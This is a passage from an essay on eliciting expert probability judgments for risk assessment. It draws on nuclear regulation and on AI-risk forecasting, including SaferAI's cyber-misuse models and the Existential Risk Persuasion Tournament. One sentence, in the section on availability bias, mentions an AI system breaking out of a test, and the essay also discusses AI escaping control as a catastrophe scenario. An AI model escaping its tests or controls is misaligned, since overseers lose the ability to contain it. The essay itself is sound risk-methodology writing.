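Even a well-defined quantity can be misreported. Experts on the same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated what share of the panel would later say that a given scenario best matched reality. The institute first presented their answers as probabilities that the scenarios would happen. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, it changed the wording after critics objected, so that the average expert now "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario by 2030. If the panel always ends up unanimous, an expected share of 23% is the same as a 23% probability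 that the panel chooses "rapid". But if 23% of the panel would choose it in almost any future, the chance that most of them do is close to zero.

### An accident tree for cyber attacks

AI researchers have recently begun to copy the nuclear approach of asking experts about individual steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), published by the nonprofit SaferAI in December, sets out a general method that multiplies frequency, probability and harm, as a reactor risk assessment does. SaferAI then applied the method to cybercrime and espionage. Those models measure harm as money lost, so they don't directly estimate the risk of AI catastrophe, but they are a serious attempt to ask experts about AI risk one part at a time.

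*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. One model covers criminal groups that break into small companies, lock their files and demand a ransom. Its risk factors are the number of groups, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. To use invented figures, if 50 groups each made 100 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeeded and each success did $200,000 of damage, the attacks would cost the victims $20 million a year.

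The probability of success depends on a chain of steps, such as getting into the network, gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines. The modellers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and left out any step whose failure would not stop the attack. For each factor, they first set a baseline that assumed no useful AI, using incident statistics and case studies, and had an expert review it.

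They then tied the factors to AI systems' scores on two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. For each of five tasks of increasing difficulty, an expert considered an AI able to solve tasks up to that difficulty and estimated how likely attackers with unrestricted access to it would be to complete a particular step, given that the previous step had succeeded.

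Unlike a one-off probability, this method lets an analyst read off a new risk estimate when a new AI system solves harder tasks, without reconvening the panel. However, the estimate is only as good as the link between solving the tasks and committing the crime. For example, neither set of tasks tests the ability to trick employees, so Murray and colleagues had to assume that the scores were still informative about it.

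### The nine experts

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to take part in a Delphi procedure, and nine agreed. Working separately, the experts gave a best guess for each question, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lay between them, and their reasons. They then met online to compare answers in a discussion led by experienced forecasters, and afterwards sent in a final round of estimates.

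The ransomware model had ten factors, and each expert estimated every factor at five difficulty levels, for a total of 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of four numbers, so two rounds required 400 numbers per expert. That was far fewer than in NUREG-1150, but it still took weeks or months of part-time work. The researchers skipped any probability with a baseline of 85% or more, since AI could not raise it much, and used the human panel for only one of the nine models.

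The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. The spread of the quantity estimates also widened as the test tasks got harder, while the spread of the probability estimates stayed about the same. The narrower spread of the probabilities doesn't show that the experts understood the attack steps better because, as Murray and colleagues point out, a probability can't go above 1. If a step already works half the time, AI can at most double its success rate. But one expert can expect twice as many attackers and another 20 times as many, which alone makes their totals differ tenfold.

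Some experts seemed confused by the task. One gave a value for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline without AI. Another gave the same answer at all five difficulty levels.

For the rest of the work, the researchers simulated experts by giving a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, five different descriptions of a cybersecurity specialist and asking for estimates in each role. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

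The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but the same model played all five roles, so their opinions were not independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* found a similarly narrow spread across 241 models from 33 developers. The middle 90% of their answers to the AI Impacts question ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far smaller range than the researchers'. An agency that used such estimates to save money would understate how much people disagree.

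### How errors multiply

Dividing a question into steps also exposes the answer to compounding error. Suppose that a catastrophe needs five things to happen. One expert gives each a probability of 0.2, and another gives each 0.1:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or 3.2 in 10,000

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Most people would regard 0.2 and 0.1 as roughly the same estimate for a single step, but when five such steps are multiplied together, the factor of two becomes a factor of 32.

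This is the worst case, because all five differences point the same way. If each of an expert's answers were equally likely to be double or half the true value, and the errors were unrelated, the product would be wrong by a factor of 32 only one time in 16. Five times out of eight it would be wrong by a factor of two, the same as a single answer. But there is no reason to expect the errors to be unrelated. Someone who thinks AI companies are careless will probably give high estimates for every step that depends on the companies' care. Murray and colleagues allow for this by drawing all the factors from the same expert on each pass of their simulation, which preserves any consistent pessimism in that expert's answers.

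The chances of success at different steps can also be related. Say that half of all companies have weak defences, so that each of five attack steps works 35% of the time, and half have strong defences, so that each works 5% of the time. Each step's average chance of success is 20%, and multiplying the five averages gives 3.2 in 10,000. The true chance that all five steps work against a randomly chosen company is about 26 in 10,000, roughly eight times as high, because nearly all the successes come from companies with weak defences. In the extreme case, where one hidden weakness makes all the steps succeed or fail together, the attack works 20% of the time.

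The remedy is to ask experts for the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier steps have succeeded. In this example, an expert who understood the situation would answer 20%, 31%, 34%, 35% and 35%, because an attacker who has got through two steps has probably picked a weak target. Multiplying these gives the correct overall probability. SaferAI's experts assumed only that the previous step had succeeded. That is enough if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones, but the modellers acknowledge that real attacks may not follow the modelled order.

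Better probabilities for the listed routes can't make up for a missing one. If the five-step route has a chance of 3.2 in 10,000 and the analyst overlooks another with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the true total is about four times the reported one. The Reactor Safety Study showed why searching for routes is useful. According to the Kouts committee's account, its analysts found that a break in the largest cooling pipe was not the main source of risk, and that smaller breaks could contribute more. They also found that if certain valves failed, high-pressure water could enter a low-pressure emergency system and carry radioactive material outside the containment.

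Adding unnecessary steps can make the total probability too low. If experts are reluctant to go above 90% and give that figure to each of ten practically certain steps, multiplying them gives a total of about 35%. SaferAI's modellers partly avoided this by setting some preparatory steps to 100%, reasoning that attackers who failed at them would never have launched an attempt.

### Asking for the total instead

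In an online discussion of SaferAI's work, a critic suggested that such a detailed model might do no better than a direct question. An agency could describe an AI system in detail to cybersecurity experts and ask how much damage it would cause in a year. The experts would know more about the system than they could learn from two test scores. They could also allow for things the model leaves out, such as more people launching attacks when attacks prove profitable, or companies improving their defences as losses mount.

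The critic also argued that if experts agree on all the narrow questions but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. Using only their narrow answers hides that disagreement, because the organisers chose the model that combines the answers, and many of the experts might reject that model.

One of the SaferAI researchers replied that the experts had found narrow questions easier to think about. If asked for a single overall estimate, each expert might imagine a different scenario, and the analyst would mistake this for a disagreement about risk. Separate estimates also show which step contributes most, which a defender needs to know. The researcher cited older studies in which detailed questions had produced better estimates, but conceded that those results might not carry over and that multiplying the answers might cancel any gain from the narrow questions.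 The team had not yet compared the two approaches.

The critic's case against dividing an estimate into steps is strongest for AI catastrophe. An attack on a small company follows a familiar sequence, so an analyst can list the steps with some confidence. No such list exists for a loss of control over AI. The researcher agreed that this was a very different problem, for which SaferAI was pursuing a more qualitative approach. Dividing the estimate is easier to justify when an agency has to choose a safeguard, because a total of 1% doesn't help it decide which one to buy.

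SaferAI hopes eventually to ask both kinds of question and use the direct answers to check its models. An agency could do the same with a single panel. If the experts' probabilities for the steps multiply to 3.2 in 10,000 but the same experts put the total at 1%, the analyst can ask them what accounts for the thirtyfold gap. They may name a route that the model left out, notice that two of the steps tend to happen together, or decide that 1% was a careless answer.

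## Choosing the experts

After an agency writes its question, it has to choose who will answer it, and that choice can change the result as much as the physics does. The clearest case in NUREG-1150 came from the Peach Bottom plant.

### The steel shell at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom has a Mark I containment, in which the reactor vessel stands inside a chamber with a steel shell. If the core melts through the bottom of the vessel, molten fuel and metal pour onto the chamber's concrete floor and may spread to the shell. If they melt through it, radioactive material escapes early in the accident.

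The NUREG-1150 analysts asked an expert panel how likely such a hole was. Contractors had run 23 computer calculations to help the panel, but according to the Kouts committee's report, some members still thought the shell would almost always fail and the others thought it would very rarely fail. Their answers hardly changed with the conditions at the start of the event.

Some published analysis supported the optimists. Kazimi (1989), in *On the Liner Failure Potential in MARK-1 Boiling Water Reactors*, calculated how the melt loses heat to the floor as it spreads. He found that it might freeze before reaching the shell, particularly if it consisted mostly of oxides.

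Accidents in which the melt breached the shell accounted for about 90% of the plant's calculated deaths, both early and delayed, so most of the calculated harm depended on a question that had split the panel in two. The committee wrote that the combined probability "depends critically on the composition of the expert panel".

Suppose three members of a six-person panel put the chance of failure at 100% and three put it at 0%. The average is 50%. If the organisers replace one optimist with a pessimist, the average rises to 67%, and if they replace one pessimist with an optimist, it falls to 33%. If melt-through causes 90% of the estimated deaths at the 50% figure, and nothing else in the model changes, replacing that one member raises or lowers the plant's estimated deaths by 30%.

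Careful organisers could easily end up with different panels. If a field is evenly split between experts who estimate a probability of 0% and experts who estimate 100%, an agency that draws six members at random gets three from each camp only 31% of the time. In 22% of draws, at least five members come from the same camp, so the panel's average estimate is 17% or lower, or 83% or higher.

### How researchers settled the question

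The committee asked for a better resolution of the issue, and researchers produced one within a few years. Theofanous, Yan and Eltawila (1993), in *The Probability of Liner Failure in a Mark-I Containment, Part I*, replaced the single question with a chain of physical ones. They followed the melt as it left the vessel, spread across the floor, reacted with the concrete and attacked the liner (the steel shell), and put probabilities on the uncertain steps. Where rival theories implied different kinds of behaviour, they could keep the theories as separate scenarios.

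They also used experts differently. *The probability of Mark-1 liner failure*, a conference paper on the method, explains that the team gathered the earlier work on the problem and asked most of the people whose work they had used to comment on the new study. They published the comments with the team's replies. For a 1993 follow-up report, *The probability of Mark-I containment failure by melt-attack of the liner*, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Argonne and Sandia national laboratories, and the engineering firm ANATECH independently evaluated parts of the problem. Their results converged enough for the team to conclude that the issue "has been resolved".

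In a review of Mark I plants, NRC staff wrote that spraying water into the chamber could cool the steel shell and delay or prevent its failure, and that most of the plants they looked at had a diesel-driven pump that could supply the water. The settled view is that melt-through is very unlikely if water covers the floor and likely if the floor is dry. An average of about 50% would therefore have been far too high for a wet floor and too low for a dry one. The panel members' real mistake may have been giving nearly the same answer whatever the conditions.

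This approach made the choice of experts matter less. A reviewer who disagreed with the study had to identify a faulty step, so replacing one reviewer would not by itself have moved the result by 17 points. The team still chose the framework and decided when it had answered a criticism, and its members came from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the NRC. The independent evaluations partly address the concerns this raises.

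An agency can copy this only where a question breaks down into steps that people can calculate or test. If a panel on AI catastrophe splits as the Peach Bottom panel did, nobody can yet work through the steps and show which camp is right. The panel's average estimate will then depend mostly on how many people from each camp the organisers invited.

### Analysts and experimenters

The Kouts committee complained more broadly that the panels had too many analysts and too few people with practical engineering experience, and too many people who used data compared with those who produced it.

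The panel on pressure inside the containment fits that description. In an appendix to NUREG-1150, the NRC calls the panelists "experienced severe accident analysts" and names all six with their employers. Three worked at national laboratories, including one at Sandia, which was leading the study, and three worked at engineering or consulting firms. None came from a university or a company that ran reactors.

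For the Surry plant, estimates varied about as much between members as between accident conditions, so the choice of whom to ask mattered roughly as much as whether the hole in the vessel was large or small.

Experimenters know things that their published results may not convey. The same appendix reports that tests with water under the vessel were inconclusive, partly because the reaction between the debris and the water tended to destroy the test equipment. Someone who had worked on those tests would probably know better how far to trust the surviving measurements than someone who had only fed them into a computer code. Experimenters may also trust their own results too much, which is a reason to include both experimenters and code users on a panel.

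The organisers defended their choices by saying they had sought a wide range of views, with members from national laboratories, government, universities and industry. The committee credited them for this and thought the panels were better than those for the first draft, but said the effort had not always succeeded. Part of the trouble is that people from different organisations can all do the same job, so a range of employers doesn't guarantee a range of experience.

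AI panels could easily repeat this mistake. A panel of policy researchers from a university, a charity and a government institute may look diverse even if none of its members has ever trained a large model or tested one for dangerous behaviour.

### The 1996 rules

The Department of Energy, which wanted to build the waste repository at Yucca Mountain, ran into a different problem. Kotra and colleagues record that critics had faulted it for relying almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors. The rules they wrote for the NRC in 1996 therefore deal at length with selection. The experts should be people who:

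- have the necessary knowledge
- have shown that they can apply it
- represent a broad range of independent opinions and approaches
- are willing to have their names published with their judgments
- are willing to disclose all potential conflicts of interest publicly.

Kotra and colleagues suggest asking outsiders for nominations, including scientific academies, professional societies, industry, state agencies and public interest groups. They also warn against choosing people with similar training, who tend to start from the same assumptions. Asking six experts who learned the subject from the same professor may provide little more information than asking one of them.

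A conflict of interest can come from an institution's influence, from the prospect of financial or professional gain, or from a social or political agenda. An expert who has one can stay on the panel after declaring it in writing. The organisers put the statement on the record, tell the other panel members, and try to balance the panel with people whose interests differ. Kotra and colleagues explain that few people knew some of the subjects well, and that most of them had already worked for an interested party. The Department could even put its own staff on a panel.

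The people who run the elicitation also need to be impartial, since they choose the experts, write the questions and process the answers. Critics of a panel tend to focus on its members and overlook its organisers.

Choosing a panel to cover the full range of opinion can give rare views too much weight. If only one researcher in 50 holds a view, but one of the panel's six equally weighted experts holds it, that view receives 17% of the weight instead of 2%. A single earthquake expert had a similar effect on NUREG-1150.

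### What the NRC asks for now

Under the NRC's 2024 guidance, an expert panel should represent the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views, meaning both where most specialists stand and how far the outliers go. The staff accept that nobody can question the whole community, so the panel has to be an adequate sample.

The wording on conflicts of interest is stricter than in 1996. Experts should be free of direct and potential conflicts "to the extent practical", and should disclose any that remain, including those that only look like conflicts. They speak for themselves, not for their employers. The sponsor owns the finished report, but the panel must take responsibility for the results and be able to defend them. The sponsor's technical staff may watch the workshops, but the guidance advises against letting them join the discussion.

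The guidance also separates jobs that earlier panels tended to combine. Proponent experts make the judgments and defend them. Resource experts explain particular data or models and their weaknesses, but give no estimates. Technical integrators challenge both groups and assemble the final result, while peer reviewers follow the whole process from outside.

The second role gives the people who produce data a defined part in the process. This only partly answers the Kouts committee's complaint, because the committee wanted more of them among those who supplied the judgments. One person may hold several roles, but the staff admit that switching completely from advocate to neutral judge is difficult.

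### How many experts

The guidance gives four to six as a typical number of proponents. Large panels cost more, and their discussions can become unmanageable, leaving members without time to weigh each other's views.

Very small panels are risky. For one issue in NUREG-1150, whether a hot pipe would fail before the reactor vessel did, the analysts questioned only three experts. One gave a probability distribution. The other two said in effect that the pipe would always fail if it got hot enough for long enough, but didn't say how hot it would get. The Kouts committee couldn't see how the analysts had turned those two statements into numbers.

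A larger panel reduces the error from random selection, but quadrupling its size only halves that error. In the evenly split field described above, the average of a random panel of six typically lands about 20 percentage points from the true 50%, and the average of a panel of 24 lands about 10 points away. Adding experts does not help if the organisers draw from only one camp.

A regulator who wants to know how opinion divides across a field should use a survey, which can reach thousands of people. A panel of six is better for learning the reasons behind those opinions and testing whether they hold up in argument. Agencies make a mistake when they treat a small panel's average as a poll result.

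### Names

Both sets of NRC rules require experts to be willing to be publicly identified with their judgments. This lets readers compare an expert's estimate with the expert's background, employer and earlier statements, and gives the expert a reason to be careful.

Publishing experts' answers under their names may make them cautious. An engineer at a reactor company who privately thinks a component is likely to fail may hesitate to say so in print. The problem is probably worse for staff at AI companies, where a high published estimate could annoy an employer and a low one could annoy colleagues who work on safety. An agency could compromise by publishing the members' names and interests but identifying each set of answers and reasons only by a code letter. Readers could then see whether the high and low answers were well argued, although they could no longer check whether a particular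 employer's staff had given the low ones.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest experiment on how the choice of people affects AI risk estimates is the tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor used as evidence against forecasting. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the nuclear questions. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The rest were experts on nuclear weapons or other dangers, or studied catastrophic risk in general.

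According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants worked in teams over four stages to refine their forecasts and written reasoning. The organisers gave prizes for good reasoning. They couldn't score forecasts for 2050 or 2100 against events, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast and earned a higher score the closer the prediction came.

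For a catastrophe, the organisers asked about AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. For extinction, they asked about AI wiping out humanity or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. These were the median answers:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
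| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

After months of argument, the AI experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was still nearly six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction was about eight times as high. Suppose an agency set up a six-person panel and each member gave their own group's median for catastrophe. The panel's average would be 10.4% with five AI experts and one superforecaster, but 3.8% with one AI expert and five superforecasters.

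The participants with the best reciprocal scores were less worried. Among the top fifth, the 16 superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the five AI experts gave 0.24%. An agency could take this as a reason to trust the lower numbers, and some evidence suggests that people who do well at reciprocal scoring are also good at short-range forecasting.

Superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting what other superforecasters would say. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their high scores may partly reflect how well they know each other's views. Five AI experts are also too few to support much of a conclusion.

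A follow-up survey tested whether the two groups disagreed mainly about when advanced AI would arrive. Participants assumed that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with 0.225% in the same people's earlier answer about AI. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' median.

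The superforecasters' increase is less impressive than it looks because the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause. Superforecasters in the main tournament had already put the probability of extinction from all causes at 1%.

The two groups agreed more about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both gave AI the largest share.

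### Who is an expert on something that has never happened?

The Kouts committee thought that who counts as an expert would always be in question, however well the NRC ran its elicitations. The question is even harder for AI catastrophe. The usual evidence of expertise is a person's publications, research record and standing among peers. For an AI researcher, these show knowledge of how to build and test AI systems, but not of how governments would respond to a system that escaped control or how hard it would be to kill everyone.

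Superforecasters have been accurate mainly on short-range political and economic questions. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that this skill extends to technical subjects, the distant future or unprecedented events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on the tournament's 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds, however, that superforecasters in particular underestimated AI progress.

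The NRC's rules would exclude most superforecasters from a panel on AI. Kotra and colleagues think it useful for members to know some statistics and decision theory, but say organisers shouldn't select for it. They expect the members to bring knowledge of the subject, and a separate specialist to teach them how to express it as probabilities. This works when knowledge of the subject is enough to answer most of the question, as it is for the strength of a steel shell. When members have little knowledge to draw on, skill at judging vague evidence matters more, which strengthens the case for including good forecasters.

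Nobody has experience of the whole catastrophe, but an agency can divide the question into steps and put each one to people with relevant experience. It can ask AI engineers how likely a system is to acquire a dangerous ability, security specialists how likely the system is to get past the safeguards, and people who have managed emergencies how quickly a government would react. Under the 2024 guidance, the proponents as a group should similarly cover all the key technical areas.

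### Employers, campaigners and volunteers

The companies that build the newest AI systems have the best information about them, so an agency can't sensibly leave out their staff. But the staff's interests could bias their estimates in either direction. An employee who owns shares may want the public to think the products are safe, because strict rules would cost money. A company can also benefit if people believe its technology is powerful enough to be dangerous. An agency that assumed company staff always underestimate the risk could therefore adjust their estimates in the wrong direction.

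Regulators could adopt two measures from the NRC's practice. The first is to make each expert declare salary, shares, grants and consultancies, and then balance the panel. The second is to ask company staff to act as resource experts, who show the panel their test results and explain the weaknesses, while people without a stake in the company give the probabilities. Under the second measure, the panel loses some well-informed judgments and has to trust the staff to show it the unfavourable results.

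Campaigning raises the same difficulty. Under the 1996 rules, promoting a political agenda is a possible conflict of interest, which would cover researchers who campaign to stop AI development as well as those who campaign against regulating it. But a person may campaign because of what the evidence shows. One team in the tournament observed that most of the research on nuclear winter, the possible cooling of the climate by smoke from burning cities, seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control, but that it was "hard to tell which direction the causation" ran.

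Self-selection can bias a panel even when no member has a conflict of interest. People who fear that AI will cause a disaster have a reason to study AI safety, and those who think the idea absurd rarely make a career of it, so a panel made up only of AI safety researchers will tend to give high estimates. Many people who build AI may lean the other way, since those who thought the work very dangerous may have avoided it or left.

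The tournament's nuclear questions show a similar pattern outside AI. The median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 8% among the nuclear experts and 4% among the superforecasters. For extinction, the medians were 0.55% and 0.074%. The nuclear experts may have known more, but a survey of 478 college graduates without special knowledge found even higher medians, 10% for the first question and 2% for extinction. High estimates can come from both the best-informed and the least-informed people, so the size of an estimate is weak evidence of how much the forecaster knows.

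An agency can show these effects by reporting each group's results separately. *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey in which the institute does this for AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The agency can also publish how many people it invited and, as far as it knows, how those who declined differ from those who accepted. In SaferAI's ransomware panel, the 34 experts who did not take part could have changed the result more than any rule about the nine who did.

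## Training experts and scoring their judgment

A well-chosen panel can still give poor probabilities. An engineer may know a great deal about how steel fails but have no practice in saying how unsure she is. Analysts can train the experts first, order the questions to limit common errors, and then adjust each expert's answers based on how accurate that expert has been.

### Overconfidence, anchoring and availability

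Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, so the truth falls outside them more often than their stated confidence implies. The NRC's 2024 guidance cites research in which people gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer, but only 30 to 60% of the ranges did.

Overconfidence badly distorts a risk assessment because the model draws its values from the experts' ranges. Suppose an expert puts the chance of early containment failure between 2% and 10% when the evidence justifies a range of 1% to 30%. The model will rarely draw a value above 10%, so the top of the calculated risk range will be about a third of what it should be.

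Anchoring means starting from a number that happens to be at hand and adjusting it too little. An expert who remembers a test in which the pressure rose by 4 bar may estimate a rise of 5 bar for conditions that would raise it by 8.

Availability bias means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The NRC staff note that people overestimate the frequency of tornadoes, which get heavy press coverage, and underestimate that of common influenza. A researcher who has just read about an AI system breaking out of a test may raise her estimate of the probability of catastrophe for the same reason.

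### Training beforehand

In a 1987 report for the NRC, *Methods for the elicitation and use of expert opinion in risk assessment*, the consulting firm Pickard, Lowe and Garrick reviewed five uses of expert opinion in nuclear risk studies, including estimates of human error, earthquake hazard and containment behaviour. The firm found that most studies made little use of specialists in judgment and probability and relied instead on the technical experts' common sense, which was not always adequate. It also found evidence that analysts can use expert opinion well in practice.

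The NRC staff now recommend several training sessions. Experts learn why the agency wants the numbers and what a wrong answer could lead to. They see real examples of each bias and practise stating their beliefs as probabilities. They also do calibration exercises, comparing their stated confidence with how often they are right. The first session should come before the experts receive the technical data, because they may otherwise anchor on the first figures they see.

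The staff write that training "is not a remedy for cognitive bias" and that specialists sometimes show more of it than novices do. Telling people about their biases had little effect in published experiments and in several NRC elicitations that the staff watched. Teaching the rules of probability helped in some circumstances when people also did exercises and got feedback. Because some bias will remain, the staff want the final report to list its likely sources.

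Training seems to help more with the simpler problem of putting beliefs into numbers. In an NRC project on human error, some experts said they had no idea what their very small numbers meant, and some gave no estimate when they expected the probability to be very low. After a session on small probabilities, they explained their reasoning better and gave more consistent estimates. Those estimates may still have been wrong, and there was almost no direct data to check them against.

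The exercises also need to resemble the real task. In a project on fire-damaged cables, the organisers asked the experts to predict results at the 2012 Olympic Games, and several didn't bother because they saw no connection with their work. Experts on leaking valves practised with fairly large probabilities, but then had to estimate leak rates of about 1 in 100 million per hour, or one leak per valve in roughly 11,000 years.

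People who estimate the chance of human extinction need this kind of practice too. The 750,000-fold gap between answers given as percentages and answers given as odds suggests that many of them have little feel for small probabilities.

### The order of the questions

Interviewers can reduce anchoring by asking for the extremes before the best estimate, as the NRC staff recommend. An expert who gives a best estimate first tends to build a narrow range around it.

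Suppose an expert is estimating how far the pressure in a containment will rise when the reactor vessel fails. The interviewer asks for a value that the expert thinks has only a 1% chance of being exceeded, and the expert says 6 bar. The interviewer then asks the expert to imagine that the real rise was 6.9 bar, 15% higher, and to explain how that could have happened. If the expert can give a plausible explanation, perhaps that all the hydrogen burned at once, the limit should go up. The interviewer repeats this at the low end before asking about the values in between.

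The staff say that research strongly supports this order. An interviewer could use the same technique with someone who is sure that next year's AI systems will solve at most 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but an online survey that asks for a single percentage could not.

### Seed questions

Even after good training and a careful interview, analysts don't know which experts are still overconfident. Some analysts widen the experts' ranges by a rule, as analysts later did in the NRC's study of pipe breaks. Others ask seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon know but the experts do not. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, built a scoring method around such questions. He calls it the classical model because it resembles classical statistical testing.

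Goossens and Cooke say in *Expert judgement* that seed questions should be as similar as possible to the real ones, and that ten are enough. For example, researchers can't practically measure how wide a toxic cloud is 50 kilometres from its source, but they can measure it at one kilometre. General-knowledge questions are no substitute, because people's scores on almanac questions don't predict how well they do in their own field, as Cooke and Goossens (2008) report in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*.

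Analysts sometimes choose poor questions for scoring experts. In a study of space debris, they asked experts how many tracked pieces had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random. The scores therefore measured little of what the experts did know.

### The calibration score

For each seed question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, judging that the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the low value, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one and a 95% chance of lying below the high one. These values divide the scale into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

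Let p stand for these expected shares, s for the shares that actually occurred and N for the number of seed questions. The analyst calculates a measure of mismatch, D, by adding up one term for each interval:

D = 2N × the sum of s × ln(s/p)

D is zero when the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate probabilities would get a D at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from the upper tail of the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the fourth share follows from the other three.

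| Where ten true answers fell (lowest to highest interval) | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 0, 8, 2, 0 | 6.0 | 0.11 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |

The ranges given by the expert in the first row missed six answers out of ten, when they should have missed about one. Someone with accurate probabilities would do that badly only about twice in a thousand tries. The second expert's ranges contained every answer, but this expert usually guessed too high. The third expert's ranges also contained every answer, but this expert scores below the fourth because ranges that never miss are probably too wide. The 0.83 in the last row is the highest possible score with ten questions. Small differences between scores mean little because the chi-square distribution is only an approximation for so few questions.

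The score doesn't measure how far an answer is from the true value. In a study of Dutch office rents, only 4 of the 16 true rents were above the medians of the five experts' averaged distributions, so the average scored 0.056. The best-scoring expert scored 0.33, but the average's medians were slightly closer to the true rents than that expert's.

### Information and weights

An expert can get a decent calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores information, meaning how narrow the ranges are. Suppose the analysts use a scale from 0 to 100. An expert who gives 5, 50 and 95 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles gets an information score of 0, because those values make every point on the scale equally likely. One who gives 20, 50 and 80 gets 0.23, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 gets 1.15. An expert's overall information score is the average across questions.

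Since the information score doesn't depend on the truth, anyone can raise it by pretending to be certain. Cooke therefore multiplies it by the calibration score and weights each expert by the product. A cautious expert with a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.23 has a product of 0.19, and a bold one with scores of 0.002 and 1.15 has about 0.002, so the cautious expert gets about 99% of the weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score on the seed questions.

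In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, a single expert received all the weight. They advise telling an uneasy client that zero weight doesn't mean zero value, because the weighted experts have already contributed what a zero-weighted expert knows. This defence is weak if the panel holds two rival theories. At Peach Bottom, one camp might have scored better on seed questions that had little to do with melting steel, and the method could then have removed the other camp's view entirely.

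### Do the scores hold up on new questions?

By 2008, the Delft database covered 521 experts on subjects ranging from nuclear accidents to volcanoes and falls from ladders. Its results give good reason to test experts, since even the best expert in 12 of the 45 panels had a calibration score of 0.05 or lower. Later results were not much better. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 were statistically accurate.

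Equal weighting, the method used in NUREG-1150, corrected much of this. The equally weighted average scored above 0.05 in 38 of the 45 panels. Performance weighting, which weights experts by their scores, had a higher combined score for calibration and information than equal weighting in 44 panels. But the analysts set and tested the weights on the same seed questions, and almost any method looks good on the data used to set it up.

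Robert Clemen, a decision scientist at Duke University, asked in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) how the method performs on questions not used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Cooke (2008), replying in the same journal, wrote that Clemen believed performance weighting had no significant advantage on questions left out of the weighting. Cooke pointed out that his analysts already remove the seed questions one by one in every study and recalculate the result.

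Those recalculations show how much the combined answer depends on individual seed questions, but not whether it predicts better than a simple average. In the office-rent study, eight of the 16 seed questions were each influential enough that removing one changed the combined answer about as much as the experts differed from one another.

Clemen's test is itself biased against performance weighting. For example, an expert whose ranges miss four of ten answers, two at each end, scores 0.10. If the analyst removes one of the missed questions, the score on the remaining nine rises to 0.27, but if the analyst removes one that the expert got right, it falls to about 0.06. The expert therefore has the most influence over the questions they got wrong.

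Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights on 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the rest and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. It was less well calibrated on the held-out questions, but won because its ranges were much narrower. That should worry a safety regulator, for whom a narrow range that misses the truth is usually worse than a wide one that includes it.

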